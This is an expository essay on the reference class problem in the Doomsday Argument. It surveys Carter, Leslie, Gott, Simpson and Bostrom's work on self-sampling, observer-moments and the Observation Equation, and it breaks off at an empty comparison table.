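# The reference class problem in the Doomsday Argument

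## The Doomsday Argument, 1983 to 1993, and why it needs a reference class

The Doomsday Argument uses probability to conclude that the total number of humans who will ever live is probably smaller than we would otherwise estimate from evidence about wars, asteroids and other dangers. It starts from the roughly 60 billion humans who have lived so far. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott came up with his own version. The argument requires you to treat yourself as a random member of some group, which philosophers call the reference class. The reference class problem is that they disagree about who belongs to that group, and the conclusion changes with the answer.

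The Doomsday Argument is usually introduced with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if the left urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so the draw favours ten balls by 100,000 to one. If you thought the two equally likely before the draw, you should now be 99.999% sure that the left urn holds ten balls.

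The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, then replaces the balls with people. He compares two possible human races, one small and one large, and replaces the number on a ball with your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births. Your rank is around 60 billion. A rank that low is much more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so you should raise your estimate of the chance that ours is the small race.

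Many people object that every birth rank is improbable, so having a particular one is not evidence of anything. Bostrom replies that the odds change because the same observation has different probabilities on the two hypotheses, not because it is improbable. Since a draw such as ball number 500,000 would have proved that the urn was the large one, a draw compatible with both urns has to count as evidence against the large urn, or your beliefs are inconsistent.

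### Who contributed what

Carter was the first to put forward the Doomsday Argument, but he did not publish it. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting it at a Cambridge meeting that Martin Rees organised when Carter was about forty. The printed paper from that period, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter and McCrea, 1983), instead considers how many highly improbable steps lay on the evolutionary path to us. It concludes that there was at least one, and probably no more than two.

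According to Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to state it clearly in print. Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) also describe Leslie as expanding on Carter's largely unpublished lectures. Leslie's main addition was to combine the argument with ordinary estimates of the risks we face. Gott developed his version independently of Carter and Leslie and published it in *Nature* in 1993. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen also seems to have had the idea during the 1980s.

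### The standard calculation

Leslie's version uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. A hypothesis's probability before you consider the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. In the standard example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose that, based on what you know about nuclear weapons, asteroids and other threats, you give the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. These priors don't take your birth rank into account.

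Now bring it in. If N people will ever live, and you could with equal probability have been any of them, the chance of having your particular rank is 1/N. That is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. Bayes' theorem gives the smaller total a posterior of

(0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

You began with odds of 1 to 19, and your birth rank multiplied them by a thousand, giving 1,000 to 19. Any rank below 200 billion would have had the same effect as 60 billion, because all that matters is that both hypotheses allow it.

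The size of this change, from 5% to 98%, is the probability shift. Someone who starts out confident enough in a long future will stay fairly confident despite the shift, so the argument does not by itself predict that doom is near. With these two totals, a person whose prior for the smaller one was one in a thousand would end at about even odds. Leslie's own estimate moved less than the one in the textbook example. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reports that the argument led him to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%.

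Everything here depends on the 1/N. In the urn game a hand really did draw a ball at random, whereas nobody drew you from a pool of humans past and future. Bostrom therefore states the missing premise as a principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. (He later replaced whole observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience.)

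To make SSA plausible, Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Each cell holds one prisoner, who cannot see its outside colour. If you are one of the prisoners, you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue. Prisoners who all bet at any other odds would expose themselves, as a group, to a guaranteed loss. The reasoning does not require a random draw, so it holds whether a lottery put you in your cell or you have been there since the beginning of the universe.

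The dungeon is an easy case, though, because its prisoners do not know their colour, whereas we know our birth rank. In 1996 Bostrom thought this hardly mattered, because anyone who had never taken their rank into account should do so now. He was more cautious in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002). There he argues that to compel a sceptic, one would have to describe a situation in which the sceptic has all his present evidence except his rank and would accept the 1/N probabilities. Bostrom tries a case with a million intelligent species, where you cannot tell your place among all observers. It fails because you would still know that you were about the 60 billionth human. He leaves the matter open, so the urn analogy is persuasive but not a proof.

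### How the class changes the answer

In the dungeon, the number of prisoners was fixed and it was obvious whom to count. The two hypotheses about humanity differ in how many observers there will be, so the result depends on who belongs to the reference class. For example, with the same totals and priors, the larger total might consist of 200 billion humans followed by 199.8 trillion posthumans, descendants or successors whose minds differ greatly from ours.

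If your reference class includes posthumans, it has 200 trillion members on the second hypothesis, which makes your low rank a thousand times less likely than on the first. The probability of the smaller total therefore still rises from 5% to 98%. If the class excludes posthumans, it has 200 billion members on both hypotheses. The chance of your rank is then one in 200 billion on either, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%.

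So the choice of who counts as an observer "like you" determines whether the argument makes doom nearly certain or a remote risk, although no fact about nuclear weapons or asteroids has changed. The choice also affects what the conclusion means. Bostrom points out in the thesis that an argument restricted to humans could at most show that the human phase will end before vastly more humans have lived. That phase could end through extinction or through a change into posthumans.

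*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives a simpler case of the same kind. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10, and on tails he creates the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If the reference class includes chimpanzees, you had only a 1% chance of being in those rooms on tails, so you should be 99% sure of heads. If it doesn't, the probability of heads stays at 50%. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on the intellectual capacities of chimpanzees when you already know that you are not one.

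Every statistical inference needs a population, and a pollster can say why theirs is the electorate. Carter and Leslie left the Doomsday Argument with no comparable rule for choosing its reference class, only the instruction to think of oneself as typical. The problem is therefore more than the difficulty of specifying a population. Leslie's view that one may draw the class more or less as one likes makes the missing rule harder to ignore.

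### Gott's interval

Gott's version seems at first to avoid these complications. He reasons that if there is nothing special about the moment when you observe something, you are probably not seeing it very near its beginning or end. There is a 95% probability that the present falls in the middle 95% of its duration. At the start of that period, 1/40 of the duration has passed, so the future will be 39 times as long as the past. At the end, 39/40 has passed, so the future will be 1/39 as long as the past. There is therefore a 95% probability that the future duration is between 1/39 and 39 times the past duration.

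Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. It fell twenty years later, well inside the interval. For *Homo sapiens*, he takes a past of 200,000 years and predicts a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. In a popular version for *New Scientist*, Gott defends the method by arguing that we have "no actuarial data on other intelligent species", so this estimate may be the best we can find.

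Gott's sampling group consists of intelligent observers. In a PBS interview, *J. Richard Gott III*, he describes humans as "intelligent observers who can ask questions like this". Posthumans could presumably ask them too, and would count by that standard, yet the 200,000 years he uses is the age of one biological species. His result also changes when he counts births instead of years. From about 70 billion births so far, he gets between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion still to come. At the current birth rate, as Olum reports, humanity would be unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years. The upper limit falls from millions of years to thousands because Gott is now sampling from people instead of moments.

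A deeper difference from Leslie is that he starts with a prior estimate of the dangers and then shifts it, while Gott's 1993 interval uses only the past duration. Bostrom points out that if you belonged to a gang with explosives in the truck, ready to blow up Stonehenge tonight, it would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age. Gott later supplied a prior that gives equal probability to every tenfold range of durations, up to some enormous limit. Olum answers that with one limit Gott suggested, the Berlin Wall would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years, which no sensible person in 1961 would have believed.

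Gott's method has a second fault, which also bears on Leslie's version. It ignores that longer-lasting things are more likely to be around when you look. For example, someone who finds a radioactive nucleus and learns its age should still expect it to survive as long as the decay law implies. Gott's rule would change that forecast based on the nucleus's age, but the change disappears once you allow for the greater chance of coming across long-lived nuclei.

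### The Self-Indication Assumption

A similar correction is available for the Doomsday Argument. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom gave it the name and rejects it. If the support is proportional to the number of observers, it removes the probability shift exactly. Write P(N) for the prior probability that N observers will exist in total, and read ∝ as "is proportional to":

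- P(N, given that you exist) ∝ N × P(N)
- P(your birth rank, given N and that you exist) = 1/N
- P(N, given that you exist and have this rank) ∝ 1/N × N × P(N) = P(N)

In the standard case, your existence alone lowers the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 0.005%, and your birth rank then raises it back to 5%. Whether the reference class includes posthumans no longer matters either, because the two effects cancel if it does and neither arises if it doesn't. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, first raised the objection in 1992. In his thesis, Bostrom credits Kopf and colleagues with showing that the cancellation is exact.

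Whether to accept SIA depends on what kind of evidence your own existence is. Olum imagines that you are in a large pool of experimental subjects. An experimenter tosses a coin and takes ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. If she picks them at random, being picked is strong evidence of tails. If she had promised to include you either way, it is no evidence. Olum thinks existence resembles the random pick, since she could not have made the same promise to everyone in the larger group. Bostrom denies that there is any pool. In his view, only people who actually exist can regard themselves as samples, so your existence shows that there is at least one observer but not how many.

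The main objection to SIA is that it favours populous universes far too strongly. In Bostrom's example, physicists have narrowed the options to two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier. Olum sides with the philosopher, provided that the theories really were about equally probable before anyone counted observers. He adds that perhaps theories that posit larger universes should have lower priors. Bostrom finds the philosopher's confidence harder to accept than the Doomsday Argument itself, though he does not think we have to choose between the two.

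## Leslie's replies and the first objections to them, 1989 to 1999

Leslie rejected SIA, so he could not use it to make the choice of reference class irrelevant. He had to say who counts as human, and the word is vague. Bostrom pointed out in 1996 that there was a long period when our ancestors were neither clearly apes nor clearly humans, and that in the future we may change into something else or be replaced by computers, which the roboticist Hans Moravec called our "mind children". Bostrom thought some vagueness harmless, but he feared that this much would leave the conclusion with little practical use and might be a sign of a deeper fault.

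Where the reference class begins matters much less than where it ends. If you leave ten billion early humans out of the standard example, both totals shrink by ten billion, but the larger is still about a thousand times the smaller, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 98%. Leaving out posthumans can bring it back down to 5%.

Leslie foresaw the complaint that starting the class when humans split from Neanderthals is close to starting it with one's own birth. The economist Robin Hanson took this further in a mailing-list exchange. In *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, Hanson (1998) argued that it is biased to define the class strictly in the past but generously in the future. Doing so places us earlier in the order than an even-handed class would, which makes the total seem smaller. In the same exchange, Bostrom (1998) remarked that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered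 excluding posthumans for being too different from us.

### The next few centuries

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie begins his discussion of the reference class by suggesting that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He thinks the argument can warn us even if we ask only whether humanity will survive the next few centuries, which would be heavily populated if no disaster came. There would also be little chance in that time of transferring human thought to machines in a way that led people to call the machines human.

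Bostrom answers in his thesis that many people who had thought seriously about such machines, among them Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, expected them to arrive well within the first half of the 21st century. Leslie likewise reports in his 1996 article that AI researchers often predicted that machines would surpass us within the next hundred years, and that several thought it might be good if computers replaced us all. He doubts that computers would ever be truly conscious, which may be a reason to leave them out of the reference class but doesn't affect how soon they will arrive.

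Restricting the question to a few centuries also removes most of the probability shift. To convert births into years, Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* assumes that the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years. That gives 150 million births a year, so five centuries would add 75 billion people to the 60 billion born so far. If no one later is counted, the total is only 2.25 times as large with survival as with immediate extinction, and a 5% prior for extinction rises to about 11%. Leslie's estimate rose from 5% to 40%, which requires a total nearly thirteen times as large. At this birth rate, a rise that large depends on counting people who live thousands of years from now, when it is least clear who will be human.

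### Shades of red

Leslie's main proposal is that we can choose the reference class, which he writes "might be made more or less what one liked". If you want to know how many balls in an urn of many colours are red, you have to decide whether pink and purple count, but you can do the calculation either way, because you are simply asking about different sets of balls. Similarly, we may count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if we care about them, or count only two-armed people with minds like ours if we care only about those.

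In 1996 Bostrom accepted this as part of the answer. He thought that someone interested in the number of blue-eyed humans could do the calculation with blue-eyed humans as the reference class. By the time of his thesis he had found a counterexample, in which you believe that a racist has a 50% chance of succeeding with a virus that would sterilise everyone in your ethnic group. You are also convinced that other people would have enough extra children to keep the total number of people who ever live about the same.

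If your reference class is everyone, the probability of success stays at 50%, because success and failure imply the same total number of people. If it is your own ethnic group, success implies a smaller total, so your birth rank within the group makes success more likely. For example, if the group would eventually have a tenth as many members after success as after failure, the probability would rise to 91%.

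Both figures are probabilities that the virus works, so Leslie cannot say that they are answers to different questions. His analogy fails here because redefining the reference class changes the urn from which you suppose yourself drawn, whereas redefining red changes only what you ask about a ball that still came from the whole urn.

Bostrom's book has a gentler version, in which a future gene therapy may eliminate haemophilia long before humanity dies out. A haemophiliac has no special reason to expect this just because it would make her place among all haemophiliacs less unusual. Counting haemophiliacs seems unproblematic only if we assume that they will remain a roughly constant share of the population.

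The cosmologist Fergus Simpson has since revived Leslie's view. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, ranks people by the latitude of their birthplace, starting at the South Pole, and supposes that you know nothing about what lies north of yours. Simpson was born at about 56°N, and can count the people born further south among all humans, Europeans, Scots or the babies of one hospital. Each count gives a reasonable estimate of how many members of that class were born further north, so Simpson considers the variety of classes harmless. Simpson's one condition is that you don't choose a landmark because it is close to you. For example, the invention of nuclear weapons is a recent landmark, so the small number of people born since then is no reason to expect an imminent apocalypse.

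The virus case meets this condition, since an ethnic group is not a landmark picked for being recent. Simpson's analogy does show that estimates from rank succeed about equally often in any class. If every member of your ethnic group guessed that they were not among its first tenth, 90% would be right, and the same would be true if every human made that guess about humanity. These success rates are compatible, but you belong to both classes and need a single probability that the virus will work. The latitude analogy gives you no way to choose which class to use.

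### Adjusting the priors

Leslie saw that people could abuse a free choice of reference class. If you defined yours as everyone born when you were or later, you would be among its first members however long humanity lasted. He replies, crediting Carter, that such a class is harmless if you adjust your priors. The prior probability that humanity would end in the week of your birth is tiny, so Leslie argues that your early place in the class is a poor reason to expect humanity to end then.

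At roughly 130 million births a year, 2.5 million people are born in a week and 13 billion in a century. Suppose your prior for humanity ending this week, as opposed to lasting another century, is one in a billion. If the reference class starts with this week's births, it has 5,200 times as many members if humanity lasts the century, so the probability that humanity ends this week rises to about five in a million. If the class is all humans, it has 60 billion members if humanity ends this week and 73 billion if it lasts the century, so the probability rises only to about 1.2 in a billion.

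Leslie is right that neither number is frightening, but they differ by a factor of more than 4,000, even though the evidence about wars and asteroids is the same for both. Bostrom objects that the evidence behind the priors is fixed, while we can redraw the reference class in any number of ways, each producing a shift of a different strength. The priors could compensate for at most one of these shifts. You could always find a number that gives a sensible answer in Bayes' theorem, but it would no longer be your prior, because you would have chosen it to get that answer and not from the evidence.

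He shows how strange the results can become with a class of people born either on 10 March 1973, the day he was born, or after 2002. Very early in 2003, he would have been one of its first members and should have concluded that humanity would probably die out within weeks.

Bostrom uses a washing machine to explain what is wrong with such classes. Suppose a computer knows when the machine will stop, and picks a random moment in its running time for you to inspect it. If the inspection comes after two minutes and five seconds, you have good reason to think the machine will stop within about ten more minutes. But you cannot argue that, because the inspection came only five seconds after the two-minute mark, the machine will stop within thirty seconds. The computer picked from the whole running time, not just the part after two minutes. Bostrom's rule of thumb is not to define the class by reference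 to yourself. Simpson's ban on nearby landmarks has much the same effect, and neither rule excludes the ethnic group in the virus case.

### Oaks, stones and borderline minds

A reference class can also be too wide. Bostrom imagines two hypotheses, both with a total of 100 billion humans. There are also 100 billion oaks on the first hypothesis, but only a thousand on the second. If you were a random member of the class of oaks and humans, you would have an even chance of being human on the first hypothesis and would almost certainly be human on the second. Finding that you are human would then double the odds that oaks are rare. It clearly doesn't, because you could not have been an oak.

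In his thesis, Bostrom connects this restriction to the reasons for accepting SSA. Prisoners in the dungeon who ignore SSA can lose money as a group, but a stone cannot bet or be wrong, and no one can be unsure whether they are a person or a stone. These tests help less with a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. Bostrom also lists people who don't know enough about their situation to reason about it, people who could reason about it but never do, and exotic minds such as angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans. He leaves all of these open, and remarks that it may not be possible to disqualify a mind for being too intelligent.

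### People who know the argument

The computer scientists Korb and Oliver (1998), in *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, denied that anyone is a random member of the species. They pointed out that your DNA has a nearly fixed place in the order of evolution and could not have come before your ancestors' DNA. They were attacking the SSA premise, but their objection would also make it hard to include anyone very different from yourself in the reference class.

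Bostrom answers with an example of Leslie's in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (*Mind* published a later draft in 1999). An experimenter plans to rear three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You are one of them and know that you are female, but not whether your century is the one with three people or the one with five thousand. If everyone bets that the large group is of their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose. If everyone refuses to draw any conclusion because their genes fixed their sex, about half will lose. So a reference class can contain people who differ in their genes and sex and live centuries apart.

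Korb and Oliver also applied the argument to a single life. They number the minutes of a person's life from the moment the person first realises that the argument applies to it. The argument then implies that someone reading their article, who is at a very low number, should expect to die before finishing it. Bostrom replies that healthy readers have a very small prior probability of dying in the next half hour, and that even a considerable increase would leave it small. He also objects that Korb and Oliver assume, without defending it, that the reference class consists only of beings who know the argument. He calls the reference class problem "still unsolved" and serious for anyone who accepts the Doomsday Argument.

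Still, the class of people who know the argument is not absurd. Bostrom listed it as a candidate in 1996, along with people who could understand the argument if someone explained it, people who have some idea of their place in human history, and everyone who is self-aware or conscious. He noted that if the class includes only people who actually think about the argument, the narrowest candidate, the conclusion might be only that people will stop thinking about it.

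Gott's interval illustrates this, whatever its other faults. Counting from 1983, people have known the argument for 43 years. The rule gives a 95% probability that they will know it for between about 1 and 1,700 more years. That knowledge could end without humanity ending, since philosophers might have refuted the argument or lost interest in it.

The choice between a narrow class and the class of all humans matters even when both concern the same event. In his book, Bostrom shows this with the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this class will disappear exactly when humanity does, and you give extinction before 2100 a probability of 25%. Suppose also, using invented totals, that if humanity is extinct by then, there will have been 70 billion humans, 2 billion of whom knew about the discovery. If it survives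 longer, the totals will be 140 billion and 20 billion. Using all humans as your class raises the 25% to 40%, while using the narrower class raises it to 77%.

### Outsiders

Bostrom's last reply to the minutes objection is that it leaves out other people. Their moments of experience belong in the class too, and we know roughly how long people live. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) requires that there be no outsiders, meaning beings who belong in the class but are missing from the calculation.

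For humanity, the outsiders would be extraterrestrials. Suppose that they belong in your reference class and that the total number who ever live doesn't depend on what happens to us. The chance of your being the particular human you are is then one divided by the total number of humans and aliens. If there are 10^18 aliens, this chance is almost the same whether there are 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Your birth rank is only 1.0002 times as likely under the smaller human total, so the 5% prior barely changes.

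| Aliens in the class | Probability of the smaller human total |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 200 billion | 96% |
| 20 trillion | 36% |
| 200 trillion | 9.5% |
| 10^18 | 5.001% |

Bostrom works through a similar case in which we know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion, and that ours is one of them. Nearly everyone lives in a large civilisation, so finding that you are human lowers the probability that humanity is small from 5% to about 0.005%. Finding that you are among the first 200 billion humans then raises it back to 5%. This cancellation resembles the one SIA produces, but here it depends on people who actually exist.

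Leslie rejects the requirement that there be no outsiders. Bostrom suspects that this follows from Leslie's view of the reference class. If we may choose humanity as our class, aliens are not in it and cannot affect the result. But choosing the class this way brings back the contradiction in the virus case, where the other ethnic groups are the outsiders. Once you count them, you are less likely to belong to your own group if the virus succeeds, and this cancels the effect of your early place in that group.

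Bostrom's 1996 paper describes another part of their disagreement. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads or one if it lands tails. Leslie holds that if there is only one toss and nobody else exists, finding yourself alive tells you nothing about the coin. If there are many tosses, he agrees that you probably came from heads, by about ten to one. Bostrom replies that the inference doesn't require many tosses. If there is one toss but a thousand other humans exist regardless of the result, about 1% of all humans owe their existence to the toss if it landed heads, and about 0.1% if it landed tails. Learning that you are one of them therefore also favours heads by about ten to one.

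Aliens do not always let us avoid the argument's pessimistic conclusion, however. The calculations above assume that we know how many aliens there are, or what share of civilisations is small. Bostrom points out that if we merely suspect that aliens exist, the argument instead gives us reason to think that more civilisations are small than we had supposed.

Simpson develops this possibility with a million balls spread evenly over an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each. Someone pools the balls and draws a number 20. There would be 50,000 balls with that number if every urn held 20 balls, but only 50 if every urn held 20,000. The draw therefore favours small urns by a thousand to one, even though the total number of balls is the same. Simpson then replaces urns with civilisations, assumes that their sizes follow a power law, and finds an even chance that the humans still to be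 born will outnumber those born so far. This amounts to a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year for the coming century. Like Gott's interval, the figure is calculated without using what we know about actual dangers.

Simpson also reports that SIA does not change the result, provided that the number of observers does not depend on how large civilisations tend to be, so that smaller civilisations mean more civilisations. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, larger ones mean more observers, and SIA cancels the shift as before.

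Simpson's calculation also requires aliens to belong in our reference class. Simpson argues that if you forgot which country you were born in, you would think a populous one more likely. The same reasoning would apply to human colonies on other planets, and Simpson thinks it should make no difference if their inhabitants had evolved there independently. The comparison with countries is persuasive for aliens who resemble us, but much weaker for minds very unlike ours.

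## Bostrom's case against the widest and narrowest classes, 2001 and 2002

Simpson's comparison with countries leaves open how much a mind can differ from ours and still belong in our reference class. Bostrom had addressed that question in 2002, in the last three chapters of *Anthropic Bias*. He argues that the widest and narrowest classes both give wrong answers, but that several classes between them are permissible. The Doomsday Argument fails for some of these, so nobody has to accept its conclusion. Some readers mistakenly think the book rejects every reference class, as his criticism of Leslie might suggest.

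### Adam and Eve

The widest choice is the universal class, which includes every observer who will ever exist. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter that reuses parts of his 2001 *Synthese* article, Bostrom applies it to the first two humans, Adam and Eve. They know that if Eve conceives, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. If she doesn't, nobody else will ever live. A serpent assures them that they can sleep together without worrying, because they are very unlikely to be the first two people out of billions.

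Suppose that a pregnancy would lead to a total of two billion people, and that biology gives an even chance of one. If only two people ever live, Eve is certain to be among the first two. If two billion do, and she reasons as a random member of the universal class, her chance of being among the first two is one in a billion. The probability that she conceives is then

(0.5 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹,

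or about one in a billion. More medical knowledge would hardly help her, because it could only change the 0.5. Even a prior of 90% would fall to nine in a billion.

Adam is tired of hunting and tries to use this. The couple have a foolproof way of conceiving, and they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave this morning. If the prior probability of a wounded deer passing is one in ten thousand, Adam should now be 99.999% sure that it will happen.

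Bostrom thinks that under SSA the couple's resolution is evidence of a deer but does not cause one to appear, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain without causing it. SSA therefore gives Adam no magical powers. If a real Adam had tried the scheme, he would almost certainly have seen no deer, because we know, as he could not, that many people came after him. His mistake is not a good reason to reject SSA, since any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead a few people in exceptional positions. But Bostrom still finds it deeply counterintuitive that Adam and Eve would be rational to believe these things.

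Bostrom adds two cases with the same structure. In UN++, a future world government resolves to multiply the number of humans if any of a series of dangerous gamma-ray bursts occurs. It can then be confident that none will, although astronomers give each burst a 90% chance. In the other case, Quantum Joe, who is alone in the cosmos, builds a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless a quantum device outputs a zero. He should be 99.9% sure of a zero, even though its physical probability is 10%.

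According to Bostrom, Leslie is willing to accept such results unless the world is indeterministic. In that case, Leslie thinks Eve should not dismiss the risk of pregnancy, because SSA works smoothly only when the relevant part of the future is practically settled. Bostrom doubts that determinism matters, and points out that we can judge SSA by what Eve ought to believe if she knew her world was deterministic.

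Milan Ćirković has suggested that gaps in the stories make the results less troubling. Adam, for example, could hardly be certain that a child would lead to billions of people. Bostrom replies that more realistic numbers would shrink the probability shift without removing it, and would only make its strangeness harder to notice. But he has no further argument against people who, like Leslie, can live with the results, so they can go on using the universal class.

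### Observer-moments and the Incubator

In all these cases, the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. SSA causes no such trouble when the number is fixed, as in the dungeon. The definition of the reference class also seems to Bostrom to matter only when the number varies, and he takes this as a clue that the trouble comes from how the class is defined. In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he divides each observer's life into observer-moments, brief stretches of experience of equal length. Under the strong form of SSA, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

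For example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Whenever he asks where he is, he should be two-thirds sure he is in Room 1. It makes no difference whether we count his moments in seconds or minutes. Bostrom suggests it may be better to measure moments by the amount of experience than by the clock, in which case a mind running on a faster computer would have more moments per second.

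Observer-moments allow one person to have different reference classes at different times. Bostrom illustrates this with the third version of a case he calls Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the one with the black beard. Everyone knows the set-up. They spend an hour in darkness, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. At one observer-moment per person per hour, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails.

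Suppose you see that your beard is black. If all the observer-moments are in one class, the chance of being at a moment when you see a black beard is 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is a small-scale version of the Doomsday Argument. The black-bearded person exists either way, like people with early birth ranks, while the white-bearded person corresponds to the later people who may or may not exist.

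Suppose instead that the moments in darkness form one class, the moment of seeing a black beard a second, and the moment of seeing a white beard a third. When you see a black beard, your class contains only that moment on either heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Separating only the first hour from the second would not have been enough. If the people who see black and white beards still shared a class, the chance of seeing a black beard would be 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, and the probability of heads would again fall to 1/3.

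An obvious objection is that you can work out the answer before the lights come on. You know that if the coin landed heads, half the people in your situation have black beards, and that if it landed tails, all of them do. So you should think that if your beard is black, the probability of heads is 1/3. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, it seems you have to adopt that figure.

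Bostrom answers that when you learn the colour of your beard, you also lose a piece of information. In the dark you knew "this is an early moment, and I don't know the colour of my beard", which is no longer true. Bayes' theorem covers only cases where you gain information without losing any, so it doesn't require you to carry the 1/3 forward. Bostrom claims only that this makes separate classes permissible, not obligatory.

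However, the separation can lead you to trade at a loss. Suppose that in the dark you pay 66 cents, slightly less than it is worth to you, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. You get your money back if your beard is white. If your beard turns out to be black, you will value the ticket at 50 cents and be willing to sell it for that. You lose 16 cents whenever your beard is black, however the coin landed, and you could have foreseen this in the dark. In a talk at Stanford, Bostrom (2005) maintains that the method only appears to violate the usual rule for revising probabilities.

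### The Observation Equation

Bostrom then gives a formula that works for any choice of class. The Observation Equation gives the probability of a hypothesis h for someone with evidence e:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [P(w) / |R ∩ O(w)|]

The sum has one term for each possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. In each term, w is the possible world that contains the moment, P(w) is that world's prior probability, R is the moment's reference class, and O(w) is the set of all observer-moments in w. The bars mean "the number of members", so the denominator is the number of observer-moments in R that exist in w. γ is the same sum over every possible observer-moment with evidence e, whether or not h is true, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

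To apply the equation, you divide each world's prior probability equally among the members of the reference class in that world. You then add up the shares of those who have your evidence and find the fraction of that total from worlds where the hypothesis is true. A blog post, *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016), interprets each share as the prior probability of "being" that observer-moment, which turns the equation into the ordinary formula for conditional probability.

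With a single class in Incubator, the 1/2 probability of heads is split equally among four moments, giving 1/8 each, and the 1/2 probability of tails is split equally between two, giving 1/4 each. One moment in each world has the evidence of a black beard, so the probability of heads given that evidence is 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. With three classes, each of those two moments gets its world's full 1/2, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

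Bostrom explains that the division keeps SIA out of the equation. Without the division, a world would gain weight simply by containing more observers. He also says that moments outside your reference class count for no more than rocks. The equation does not determine which moments belong in the class.

### Freak observers

One might take the Incubator answer of 1/2 as a reason to make every class as small as possible. The minimal class contains only the observer-moments you cannot tell apart from your own. Someone with a pain in the toe and someone with a pain in the finger are therefore in different minimal classes. This definition is clear and not arbitrary, and it gives Eve an even chance of conceiving. It also blocks the Doomsday Argument, because your class excludes anyone who knows they were born much later than you.

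Bostrom (2002) rejects the narrowest class because of a problem in cosmology. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* starts with the radiation that black holes give off as they evaporate. The process is random, so there is a minute chance that a black hole will emit any given object, including a human brain in any particular state. Random movements in a cloud of gas could produce one too. If the universe is infinite, or just big enough, these freak observers will between them have every possible human experience.

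One theory puts the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe at 2.7 kelvins, the value astronomers have measured, and another puts it at 3.1. In a big enough universe, somebody would observe 2.7 under either theory, so the fact that somebody does cannot favour one over the other. The same would be true of every other observation in science. Assuming that observations are accurate doesn't help, because random processes would also produce small environments in which each possible reading is correct.

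The solution is to use our more specific evidence, which is that we observe 2.7. If the first theory is true, almost everyone who measures competently gets that result, whereas if the second is true, only people who are under an illusion or in some very unusual place get it. SSA therefore makes our observation far more probable on the first theory, provided that the reference class includes people who get other results. Everyone in the minimal class observes 2.7 by definition, so with that class our observation has a probability of 1 on both theories and supports neither. Bostrom proves from the Observation Equation that this happens whenever both theories imply that someone has our evidence.

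Bostrom makes the same point without an enormous universe in a thought experiment called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Two theories start out equally likely, and both imply that there are three people in three rooms. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You can see only your own beard, which is black. If your class includes all three people, your chance of having a black beard is 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so the first theory's probability rises to 2/3. With the minimal class, it stays at 1/2. The choice of class can therefore matter even when the number of observers is fixed. Bostrom considers 2/3 correct, because we use the same kind of inference to get the temperature of the radiation from our measurements.

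| Case | Universal class | Minimal class | The answer Bostrom wants |
|---|---|---|---|
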